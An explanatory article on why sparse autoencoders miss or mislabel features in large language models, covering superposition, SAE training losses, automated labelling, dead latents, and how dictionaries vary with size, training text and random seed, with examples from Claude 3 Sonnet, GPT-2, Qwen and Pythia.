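# Why sparse autoencoders miss or mislabel features in large language models

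## How sparse autoencoders are used to find features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can name. Ideally, each part stands for one concept, such as Arabic script or legal language, and the parts active on a sentence show what the model represents about it. Interest in the method began to grow rapidly in 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of it.

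Sparse autoencoders are trained on a large collection of vectors from a language model. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, each vector has 512 numbers. Later layers receive all their information through these vectors, but nothing in a vector marks which numbers carry which piece of information.

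### Neurons and superposition

In parts of the network, each number is the output of a single neuron, so reading the numbers one at a time means interpreting individual neurons. Some neurons track one recognisable property, but many do not. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron with a single meaning monosemantic.

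The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied in small networks. In this account, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and each feature has its own direction in activation space. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A model can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions, though with some interference, in which one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. Interference is less of a problem when features are rare, because two rare features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues gave a toy network five features and two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest, but when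 each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a single number stores two features, one as +1 and the other as −1. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second fails only when both features are present and cancel to zero. If each feature appears independently on 1% of tokens, this happens once in 10,000 tokens, and the decoder recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder recovers only half of that variance, however rare the features are.

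Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features sit on two neurons and are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features. The SAE method is based on the assumption of superposition, but an SAE will return a dictionary whether or not that assumption is true.

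### The network and its loss

If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large set, one can try to learn the set from many examples. An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the activation vector *x* into a list *z* of values, one for each learned unit, or latent. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's own direction and adds up the results. (Many papers call latents "features", which assumes the answer to the question under study.) In the form that Bricken and colleagues used:

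z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of D are the decoder directions, each of length one, and together they make up the dictionary. Training adjusts all of this to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term of the training loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the total latent activity multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researcher sets.

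Suppose activation vectors have two entries and the dictionary has four latents: French (1, 0), program code (−1, 0), cooking (0, 1) and law (0, −1). Suppose also that the offsets are zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. A token in a French court ruling has the activation vector (3, −2). The encoder computes 3 for French, −3 for code, −2 for cooking and 2 for law. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves two active latents, French at 3 and law at 2. The decoder returns 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, −1) = (3, −2), which matches the original vector exactly.

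With λ at 0.1 the loss is 0.5, all of it penalty. Training can lower this by shrinking the two values to 2.95 and 1.95, which adds 0.005 of error but removes 0.01 of penalty. This is why this kind of SAE systematically underestimates how active its latents are. Adding a fifth latent that points along (3, −2) lowers the loss further, to 0.36, because that latent can reconstruct the vector on its own with a value of about 3.61. So if French law is common in the training text, the loss favours a "French law" latent over the two general ones, even though the example assumed that the model stores French and law separately. This kind of pressure causes feature absorption, in which a general latent doesn't activate where a narrower one already covers its direction.

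Later SAEs differ from the ReLU SAE described above in how they determine which latents are active. A TopK SAE drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the *k* largest latent values on each token, so the researcher sets L0, the average number of active latents per token, directly. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, averaging *k* per token, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero when its value is below that threshold.

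### From a layer to a list of labels

To find features with an SAE, researchers first choose a layer of the model. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used activations from five sixths of the way through GPT-4, where they expected to find many features and less specialisation in predicting the next token than in later layers. This choice is sensible, but it requires the researcher to assume that the concept is present at that layer as a fixed direction.

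The features an SAE finds also depend on the corpus. Bricken and colleagues ran 40 million passages from the Pile, a public text collection, through their model and trained SAEs on 8 billion of the resulting vectors. One latent they found fires on an abbreviation for the journal PLOS One, which reflects how much scientific writing the Pile contains. The choice of text matters again after training, when researchers collect examples. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of web text through a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B, and 15% of the latents never fired. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. If a concept is rare in the corpus, the SAE is less likely to learn it and researchers have few examples to recognise it by.

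Researchers also choose the dictionary size and L0. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues went up to 16 million on GPT-4. Nobody knows how many features a model has, so researchers can't tell in advance which size is correct. A larger dictionary often replaces a latent with several narrower ones (feature splitting). Gao and colleagues found that allowing more active latents (a higher L0) made them harder to describe by simple token patterns, but up to a point made it more likely that some latent matched a concept they had named beforehand.

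Training a sparse autoencoder requires no labels, but it can leave much of the dictionary unused. Gao and colleagues found that without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died, meaning they permanently stopped activating. When they used countermeasures, 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent autoencoder were dead.

At this point the latents have numbers but no names. To label them, researchers run the model over a corpus again, record where each latent is active, and give some of those passages to another language model, which writes a short description. The practice goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), in which GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, though most of the descriptions scored poorly. Paulo and colleagues give the labelling model 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked. Top-activating examples,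 those on which the latent is most active, produce specific labels that miss much of what the latent does when it is less active, while passages drawn evenly from the whole range of activation strengths can produce labels too vague to be useful. A 32-token passage is also too short to reveal a pattern that spans a page.

A label written from the inputs that activate a latent can miss the latent's effect on the model's output. EleutherAI, a research group, described a latent that was active on a mixture of unrelated function words and punctuation but made the model more likely to write "she" and "her" next.

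Scoring is meant to catch bad labels. In OpenAI's original method, simulation, a model given only the label predicts how active the unit is on each token of new text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports a score of 0.55 for a latent labelled as the letter W and words beginning with it, and −0.11 for one labelled as actions performed by a subject or object. But a wrong label can also score well. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" gets a high score because it covers every case where the unit is active, and the test contains too few other uses of "stop" to show that the label is too broad.

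Paulo and colleagues therefore treat a label as a classifier and test it on passages where the latent is inactive as well as active. In detection, a judging model picks out the passages that activate the latent. In fuzzing, it decides whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the latent. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings of 81 labels, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This agreement is decent, but it only concerns whether a label fits the text shown, and random inactive passages seldom include the near misses that would show that a label is wrong. When *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons more strictly, even the most confident labels had high error rates and little causal efficacy. Newer systems, such as the one in *Automated Interpretability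 and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), work more like a careful person would, using an AI agent to propose several labels, test them, and refine and rank them.

Finally, someone can search the labels to find out whether the model represents a concept. The result depends on all the earlier choices and on whether the labelling model described the concept in roughly the words they type.

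### Probes, steering and ablation

Linear probes and difference in means can find a concept without a dictionary, but the researcher must name the concept first. A linear probe is a simple classifier, trained on labelled examples of the concept, that compares a weighted sum of the activation's entries with a cut-off. Difference in means is simpler still, subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. A successful probe shows that the information is readable at that layer, but Shi and colleagues caution that this does not show that the model uses it, since even randomly initialised networks make many properties linearly readable.

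To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to intervene on its activations. Steering adds a direction to the activations as the model runs, x′ = x + αv, where v can come from a latent, a probe or a difference in means, and α sets the strength. Bricken and colleagues gave a model a prompt that counted from 1 to 10, then pinned their Arabic-script latent at its highest observed value, and the text that followed matched the latent's label. Ablation sets a latent to zero by subtracting its value times its direction from the activations. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent for apostrophes, the model mainly became less likely to predict a following "s".

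No SAE reconstructs its input perfectly, so if a researcher replaces the whole activation with an edited reconstruction, the model also loses whatever the SAE failed to capture. The measured effect then reflects both the edit and that loss. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change to the original activation.

### The hope of 2023

Early results gave good reason for optimism. A blinded annotator on Bricken and colleagues' team rated how interpretable units were on a scale up to 14, and the median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. Latents also recurred between two models trained from different random starting points. The typical latent in one had a counterpart in the other whose activity correlated with it at 0.72. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features" which an SAE would return if its dictionary were unlimited, and that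 smaller dictionaries give a coarser summary of the same set. If so, the exact number of latents matters little, and a missing concept is mainly a reason to train a bigger dictionary. However, they allowed that there might be no correct number to find. Shi and colleagues, writing in 2026, are more guarded. They say a wider dictionary supplies more candidate directions, but separate evidence is needed to show whether these are the model's features.

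That evidence has to establish four things that a search of the labels doesn't distinguish: whether the dictionary contains the concept, in one latent or spread over many; whether the latent found represents that concept alone or a mixture of several; whether its label names that concept or something that merely accompanied it in the corpus; and whether the SAE's scores would be any worse if it failed on these points. Even the score for reconstruction, which SAEs are trained on, might not be worse. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in some models one direction accounts for so much of the variation in the activations that an SAE can score well by reproducing it accurately while getting much of the rest wrong.

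## Claude 3 Sonnet: known concepts missing from 34 million latents

If Bricken and colleagues' 2023 conjecture is right, a concept missing from a small dictionary should appear in a large enough one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained three SAEs with much larger dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. They used activations from halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. For all three SAEs, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

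Many of the extra latents went unused. The team counted a latent as dead if it never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

The largest dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest but has only about 11 times as many live latents. Many of the live latents are impressive. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures as well as in text, although the SAE's training data contained no pictures.

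### Checking the dictionary against lists

To find gaps, the team needed concepts that Sonnet certainly had information about. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet then wrote a label for each latent, and a person judged whether any label singled out the concept. A label about mid-20th-century physicists, especially Feynman, just passed, while one about mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman failed.

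Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them. Yet in the largest dictionary, the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Sonnet plainly has information about the other boroughs, but it's harder to say why the search didn't find a latent for each one. Sonnet may have a direction for each borough that the SAE never learned. It may instead identify a borough by combining broader features, in which case there is no single direction to find. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. The model may also retrieve the borough's details at some other layer. Finally, the search could have missed a latent that ranked sixth or had a vague label. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same point about failed searches in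 general, and add that because of feature absorption, an inactive latent doesn't show that the information is absent.

### How common a concept has to be

The chemical elements gave a clue to which concepts get latents. Elements that the training text mentions often almost always had one, and elements that it rarely mentions did not. The team extended the check to cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and estimated how common each was by searching the text for its name. (This overcounts a few, such as "lead".) For each dictionary they then found the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of its own latent. That frequency was always slightly below one divided by the number of live latents:

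f ≈ 1 / (number of live latents)

With 12 million live latents, a concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens has a roughly even chance of having a latent. Much more common concepts nearly always have one, and much rarer concepts seldom do. When the team rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. They speculated that this reflects Zipf's law, under which the *n*th most common item is about 1/*n* as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary with *N* live latents covers roughly the *N* most common concepts, the rarest of them has a frequency proportional to 1/*N*.

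A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion live latents, 85 times as many as the largest one had. If 65% of latents still died, the dictionary would need almost 2.9 billion in total. If a concept must appear some fixed number of times in the training data for an SAE to learn it, the SAE would also need 85 times as much data. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so it would rise about 7,000-fold. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of all the features in Sonnet. They estimated that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more computing power than training the model had taken.

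Chris Olah, who co-wrote the study, described a similar gap in the July issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He noted that the SAE had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model may have at least a hundred times as many features as the team had found. He called these rare features a kind of "dark matter". His estimate assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature, which nobody has shown.

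The rule is a problem for safety work because it depends on how often people write about something, not on how much it matters. The Sonnet dictionaries did contain latents for deception, power-seeking and sycophancy. Templeton and colleagues weren't surprised, since the model's training data contained many stories about betrayal and flattery. Biological weapons are a rarer subject, and in the September issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Bricken and three colleagues reported that even the largest dictionary had few latents specific to them. The closest matches concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs. A search of the labels for a particular technique with pathogens could easily find nothing even if the model had detailed information about it.

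A larger dictionary may also lack features that a smaller one had. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* checks 22 safety-relevant latents listed for the smallest dictionary and finds a related latent in the largest for only 7. This is one reader's informal count, and an unmatched latent may still exist under another description.

### The same model, trained on different text

Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a concept had to be common in the SAE's training text or in the model's for the SAE to learn it. The two datasets were very similar, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. A 2024 case study, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, separated the two possibilities by training SAEs on different text for the same model.

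The researchers studied refusal in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small open chatbot. Earlier work had found a "refusal direction" in chat models by taking the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing that direction from a model's activations makes the model refuse less, so the researchers knew that a good dictionary should contain it. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on 400 million tokens, one on the Pile and one on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. They kept all other settings the same and put the Pile text into chat format.

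The two SAEs scored fairly similarly on the usual measures. On chat text, the SAE trained on conversations explained 81% of the variance and the Pile SAE explained 75%. When the researchers put the reconstructions back into the model, the chat SAE recovered 96% of the predictive performance that the model loses if the layer is set to zero, and the Pile SAE recovered 95%. The SAEs differed much more on refusal, where it took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to approximate the refusal direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did.

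The best-matching latent in the chat SAE was active mostly at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The best match in the Pile SAE was often active on words like "bomb" and "terrorists", and the researchers took it to mean something like "referring to harm". They removed each latent's direction from every layer while the model responded to 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat latent's direction prevented more refusals than removing the Pile latent's, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself.

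The Pile SAE's lack of a clean "harmful request" latent is a better example of a missing latent than the London boroughs, because someone had already measured that direction in the model. Web text contains plenty of writing about harm but few harmful instructions, so a general "harm" latent reduces the training loss more than a "harmful request" latent would.

The researchers also trained SAEs on the base version of Qwen, which had not yet been trained to chat. The base-model SAE trained on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile. At least in this case, the SAE's training text mattered more than which version of the model supplied the activations.

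They tested one small model, with one SAE per dataset and no repeats from other random starting points. The gap seems to be smaller on Google's Gemma. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained existing SAEs further on the same conversations. The refusal direction rebuilt from the original SAEs had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the true one (1 would be a perfect match), and further training raised this to 0.98. These scores describe the whole reconstruction, which can draw on many latents, so even a fairly good score like 0.86 doesn't show that any single latent represents refusal.

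Sonnet does, however, offer some evidence that dictionaries carry over to new kinds of text, although they represent that text with the closest concepts that were common in their training data. The SAEs' training data contained no conversations in the format that Claude uses, but Templeton and colleagues still found latents that were active across many such conversations. In the training text, these latents were most active on interviews, film dialogue and people talking to chatbots.

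### Adding the missing text

Researchers can change an SAE's training text if it limits what the SAE learns. Anthropic did this for biological weapons by mixing synthetic passages on the subject into the training data. The latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts now responded to discussions of modifying pathogens, such as helping a virus to evade defences, and another important latent concerned the dispersal of viral particles. The report was brief and the work preliminary, but it shows that the earlier gap was at least partly in the SAE's dictionary.

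In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) retrieve existing text instead of writing new text. They start from a few examples of a subject, find similar passages in a large corpus and train an existing SAE further on those passages. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens of examples to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of web text, then used that text to adapt a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2B. To measure coverage, they listed the ten output tokens that each latent promotes most and counted how many rare physics tokens appeared on at least one list. The adapted dictionary covered far more of them than one trained further on general web text. Training repeatedly on the original examples made the dictionary worse on physics text of another kind, probably because it learned the examples' format.

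They also changed the loss. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and a rare concept hardly affects an average. Their "tilted" loss gives more weight to the passages that the SAE reconstructs worst:

tilted loss = (1/t) × log(average of e^(t × loss))

Suppose four passages have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. The average is 2, but the tilted loss is about 3.7 when *t* is 1, and it approaches 5, the highest of the four, as *t* grows. A latent that helps only with the fourth passage therefore lowers the tilted loss much more than it lowers the average. Muhamed and colleagues found that using the tilted loss improved the detection of rare concepts but somewhat reduced fine control over individual ones.

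In a practical test without the tilted loss, they used latents to remove gender information from a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses. Specialised SAEs raised its accuracy by 12.5% on the group it classified least accurately. The test used labelled data in which gender and profession were independent to choose how many latents to remove, so the result is closer to the method's best case than to what a user would get without such data.

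*Domain specific SAEs* compared three ways of specialising a dictionary on school and college textbooks, with specialised dictionaries an eighth the size of the general one, and concluded that the best choice depends on the user's needs. All these methods take much less compute than training a dictionary with a billion latents. But the researcher has to name the subject beforehand, as in a search by targeted prompts. This defeats part of the purpose of using an SAE, which was to find concepts nobody had thought to look for.

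### Why latents die

The frequency rule counts live latents, so dead ones reduce what a dictionary covers. Part of the 65% may be due to how dead latents are defined. A perfect latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would have about a 1% chance of being active anywhere in a sample of 10 million, so it would almost certainly count as dead. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial data, found that some "dead" latents still fire very occasionally, but interpreted this as a sign of poor training.

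Most dead latents are probably wasted. Once a latent is inactive on every input, the ordinary loss gives it no signal to change, so it stays inactive. A common remedy is to add a loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones failed to reconstruct. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs on the vectors that a medical search system uses to match documents, and the extra loss cut the share of dead latents from 29% to 0.4%.

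The remedy works less well on some other models. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, used identical SAE settings on GPT-2 and on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% did on AlphaFold3. They traced the difference to entries of the activation vector that are large and nearly the same on every input. With such entries, a latent's random initial weights can determine whether it is always active or never active. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent whose encoder weight on that entry starts at +0.01 receives +10 from it every time and is always active, while one that starts at −0.01 receives −10 and is never active.

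Simon and colleagues measure the problem by γ, the length of the average activation vector divided by the length of the vector of its entries' standard deviations. The share of latents that can never get above zero at the start is then

P(dead) = Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 activations. At γ = 1 almost no latents are dead. At γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, the formula gives 39%, and the limit is 50%. A TopK SAE loses many more, because the same few latents win the competition on every input. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with this kind of death and 0.89 with death from losing the TopK competition.

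Subtracting the average activation before training fixes this. On AlphaFold3, it reduced the share of latents that were dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. On the protein model ESM3, an SAE with this correction recovered more biological concepts than an uncorrected one with four times as many latents, so a dictionary's nominal size can be a poor guide to how many concepts it covers. But Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tried, using far smaller dictionaries than Anthropic's. Their explanation may account for little of what happened with Sonnet.

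A second 2026 account, *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026), does concern language models. It attributes dead latents to decoder directions that are too similar. When directions nearly coincide, a tiny change in the activation can change which latents give the best sparse reconstruction, and a one-step encoder can't reproduce such abrupt changes. Training then concentrates on a few near-duplicates and starves the rest. In the paper's dictionaries of 131,072 latents for Llama 3.1 8B, 80% to 88% of TopK latents were dead. A modified penalty that spreads activity more evenly reduced this to between 39% and 55%.

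Those TopK figures look worse than they would in normal practice because Chaudhry and colleagues left out the usual revival methods, which had kept most of Gao and colleagues' latents alive. The modified penalty also worsened reconstruction, reducing explained variance from 66% to 47% with about 128 latents active per token. The study did not test whether people could interpret the revived latents. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute some of the remaining dead latents to the limited training text, which may contain too few examples to activate very specialised latents. Those latents would need more text even with a better training method.

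### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE's reconstruction error is almost no help in finding the rarest missing concepts, because it is averaged over all tokens. If a concept appeared in one token in a billion and the SAE failed completely on that token, the average error would rise by about a billionth. Researchers could reduce the error almost to zero and still have no latent for that concept.

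The reconstruction error in today's SAEs is far from zero, and researchers now also call it "dark matter". Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. For each token, they subtracted the SAE's reconstruction from the true activation, then used a linear map to try to predict the remainder from the activation. If an SAE lacked only one direction, at right angles to all the others, the prediction would be perfect, because the error would be the activation's component along that direction.

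The linear map predicted the error surprisingly well, explaining between 15% and 72% of its variation, depending on the SAE. A similar method explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. These results suggest that SAEs fail in a regular way across whole regions of activation space. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

As dictionaries grew with L0 fixed, the part that the linear map could not predict stayed about the same size in the middle layers of Gemma 2, while the predictable part shrank. In other layers, the unpredictable part fell a little. Since adding latents reduces only the predictable part, Engels and colleagues reason that it contains most of the features still to be learned. They tested this by training new SAEs on each part separately. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against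 54% for the one trained on the predictable part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower for interpretability. Both differences are consistent with their reasoning but modest.

If the trend in the middle layers continues, no dictionary of this kind, however large, will remove all the error at a fixed L0. Some of the remaining error may not be a sum of separate directions. Engels and colleagues also kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best latents on each token. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the unpredictable part, so a weak encoder isn't the main cause of that part. Allowing more active latents per token did reduce it, but made the description less sparse.

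## GPT-2 and Llama: dictionaries that change with size and random seed

A larger dictionary adds rarer concepts, but it also tends to divide the common ones differently. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on a one-layer model. The 512-latent dictionary had a single latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. That latent seemed to be active on every token of such strings. The 4,096-latent dictionary had three base64 latents, and the 16,384-latent one had many more.

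Two of the three base64 latents were easy to tell apart, because one was active mainly on letters and the other mainly on digits. Both made more base64 likely to follow, but the digit latent gave much less weight to another digit. This makes sense because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so one digit token never directly follows another. The third latent had no obvious rule until the team noticed that it responded strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces. Its top-activating examples contained base64 that encodes readable text, while those of the other two did not. The method found this distinction without anyone looking for it, which counts in its favour.

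This kind of feature splitting fits the 2023 conjecture well, since the three latents together cover what the single one covered. But Bricken and colleagues also noticed that the relation between dictionary sizes was more complex than a tree, because latents at one size could merge as well as split to form latents at the next. A merged latent isn't a finer piece of an earlier one, so if larger dictionaries combine concepts as well as divide them, there is less reason to expect them to converge on one list of features.

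### Moving latents between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs converge on a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They trained eight ReLU SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, doubling the dictionary size each time from 768 to 98,304 latents. All eight used the same sparsity penalty, and L0 stayed between 35 and 44.

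Stitching is a procedure for comparing two dictionaries. It adds the contribution of a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller SAE's output. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the combined SAE includes it twice.

The counts come from an earlier write-up by Bussmann and Leask, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*. They added the latents of the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one, one at a time. They also measured the cosine similarity between each added latent's decoder direction and the closest direction in the smaller dictionary, and set a threshold of 0.7.

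| Closest match in the smaller dictionary | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less ("novel") | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 ("reconstruction") | 281 | 598 |

One of the novel latents was active on "make sure". The closest latent in the smaller dictionary was for words like "suggest" and "note", with a similarity of only 0.35. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

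In the other row of the table, about a third of the latents that supposedly had a counterpart still lowered the error. Bussmann and Leask say they chose the threshold somewhat arbitrarily, and for two dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B a threshold of 0.4 worked better. The number of latents that count as new therefore depends a good deal on the threshold, but the existence of new latents does not.

Leask and colleagues grouped each reconstruction latent with its counterparts in the smaller dictionary, then replaced the smaller dictionary's latents with the larger one's, a whole group at a time. These swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents. By adding the novel latents and then swapping the rest, they could turn one dictionary into the next size up in small steps. So a larger dictionary uses its extra latents partly to represent new information and partly to describe more briefly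 what the smaller one already represented. A commenter on the original post pointed out that, as a result, a dictionary of any one size splits some features too finely and misses others that are too rare for it to find at that size.

### Blue squares and Einstein

Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes, and every object has one colour and one shape. A dictionary with six latents can describe any object by activating two of them, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one is active at a time.

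Training favours the nine combinations for the same reason it favoured a "French law" latent over "French" and "law". Suppose the six directions are at right angles to one another and a blue square has strength 2 in both "blue" and "square". The separate latents have a total activity of 4, while a "blue square" latent, whose direction lies halfway between the two, needs a value of only √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83. Both reconstructions are exact, so with λ at 0.1 the loss is 0.40 for the six-latent dictionary and 0.28 for the nine-latent one, before any shrinking of the values. Training a TopK SAE also favours combined latents, since each takes up one of the *k* places instead of two.

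Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 latents if each is represented separately, or 100 if each latent represents a combination, so only a large dictionary has room for the combinations. In this example, making the dictionary bigger takes it further from what the model represents. A search of the larger dictionary for "blue" returns three latents, each with a shape in its label, and ablating one of them doesn't affect the model's other blue objects.

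The example also shows a weakness in the 0.7 threshold. "Blue square" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of its two parts, so it just falls into the reconstruction group, which is correct. A latent made of three equal parts would have a similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even though it contains nothing new. Measuring the error as well partly guards against this mistake, because adding information that is already there should usually increase the error.

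Leask and colleagues looked for combined latents in a real dictionary by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. The meta-SAE represents each direction with about four of its own 2,304 latents. It split the latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany", "famous person" and words that start with a capital E. It split the latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

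Given only the labels of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The four wrong answers were random latents, though, so they were probably easy to rule out. The parts also resembled latents that an ordinary SAE, about the same size as the meta-SAE, had found in GPT-2 itself. When the team replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the closest ones from the ordinary SAE, the meta-SAE's reconstructions became only slightly worse.

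This is good evidence that the directions have parts in common, but weaker evidence that "Einstein" is only a combination of such parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and some of the unexplained variance could be specific to Einstein. GPT-2 may have a direction for Einstein that lies close to "scientist" because the two make similar words likely to come next. Bricken and colleagues had suggested the same reason for the clusters they saw.

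Leask and colleagues tested how well the single best latent in each dictionary could detect a known concept, such as the sentiment of a review. The relation between dictionary size and accuracy was complicated and varied by dataset, so they advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task. This advice doesn't depend on how one interprets the Einstein example.

### Two runs on the same data

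Researchers choose an SAE's dictionary size deliberately, but most never think about the random seed, which sets its initial weights. The seed seemed harmless in GPT-2, where Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size and found that 94% of latents had a match above 0.7.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) got a very different result in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed. Because latents come in no particular order, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair them one to one across the two dictionaries and maximize total similarity, once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity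 of at least 0.7 each time.

Only 42% of the latents were shared. For dictionaries of 131,072 latents on Meta's Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

The share of latents unique to one SAE falls slowly as more runs are compared. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. The curve that best fitted this decline levelled off above zero, which suggests that each new run would still produce some latents not found in the others.

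Labels for the unshared latents scored lower on average, but some scored well. One latent in the first Pythia dictionary was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. Its partner in the second dictionary was barely similar, and had a vague label about characters inside longer words that scored 0.56. A researcher who trained only the second SAE could easily have concluded that Pythia had no feature for these citations.

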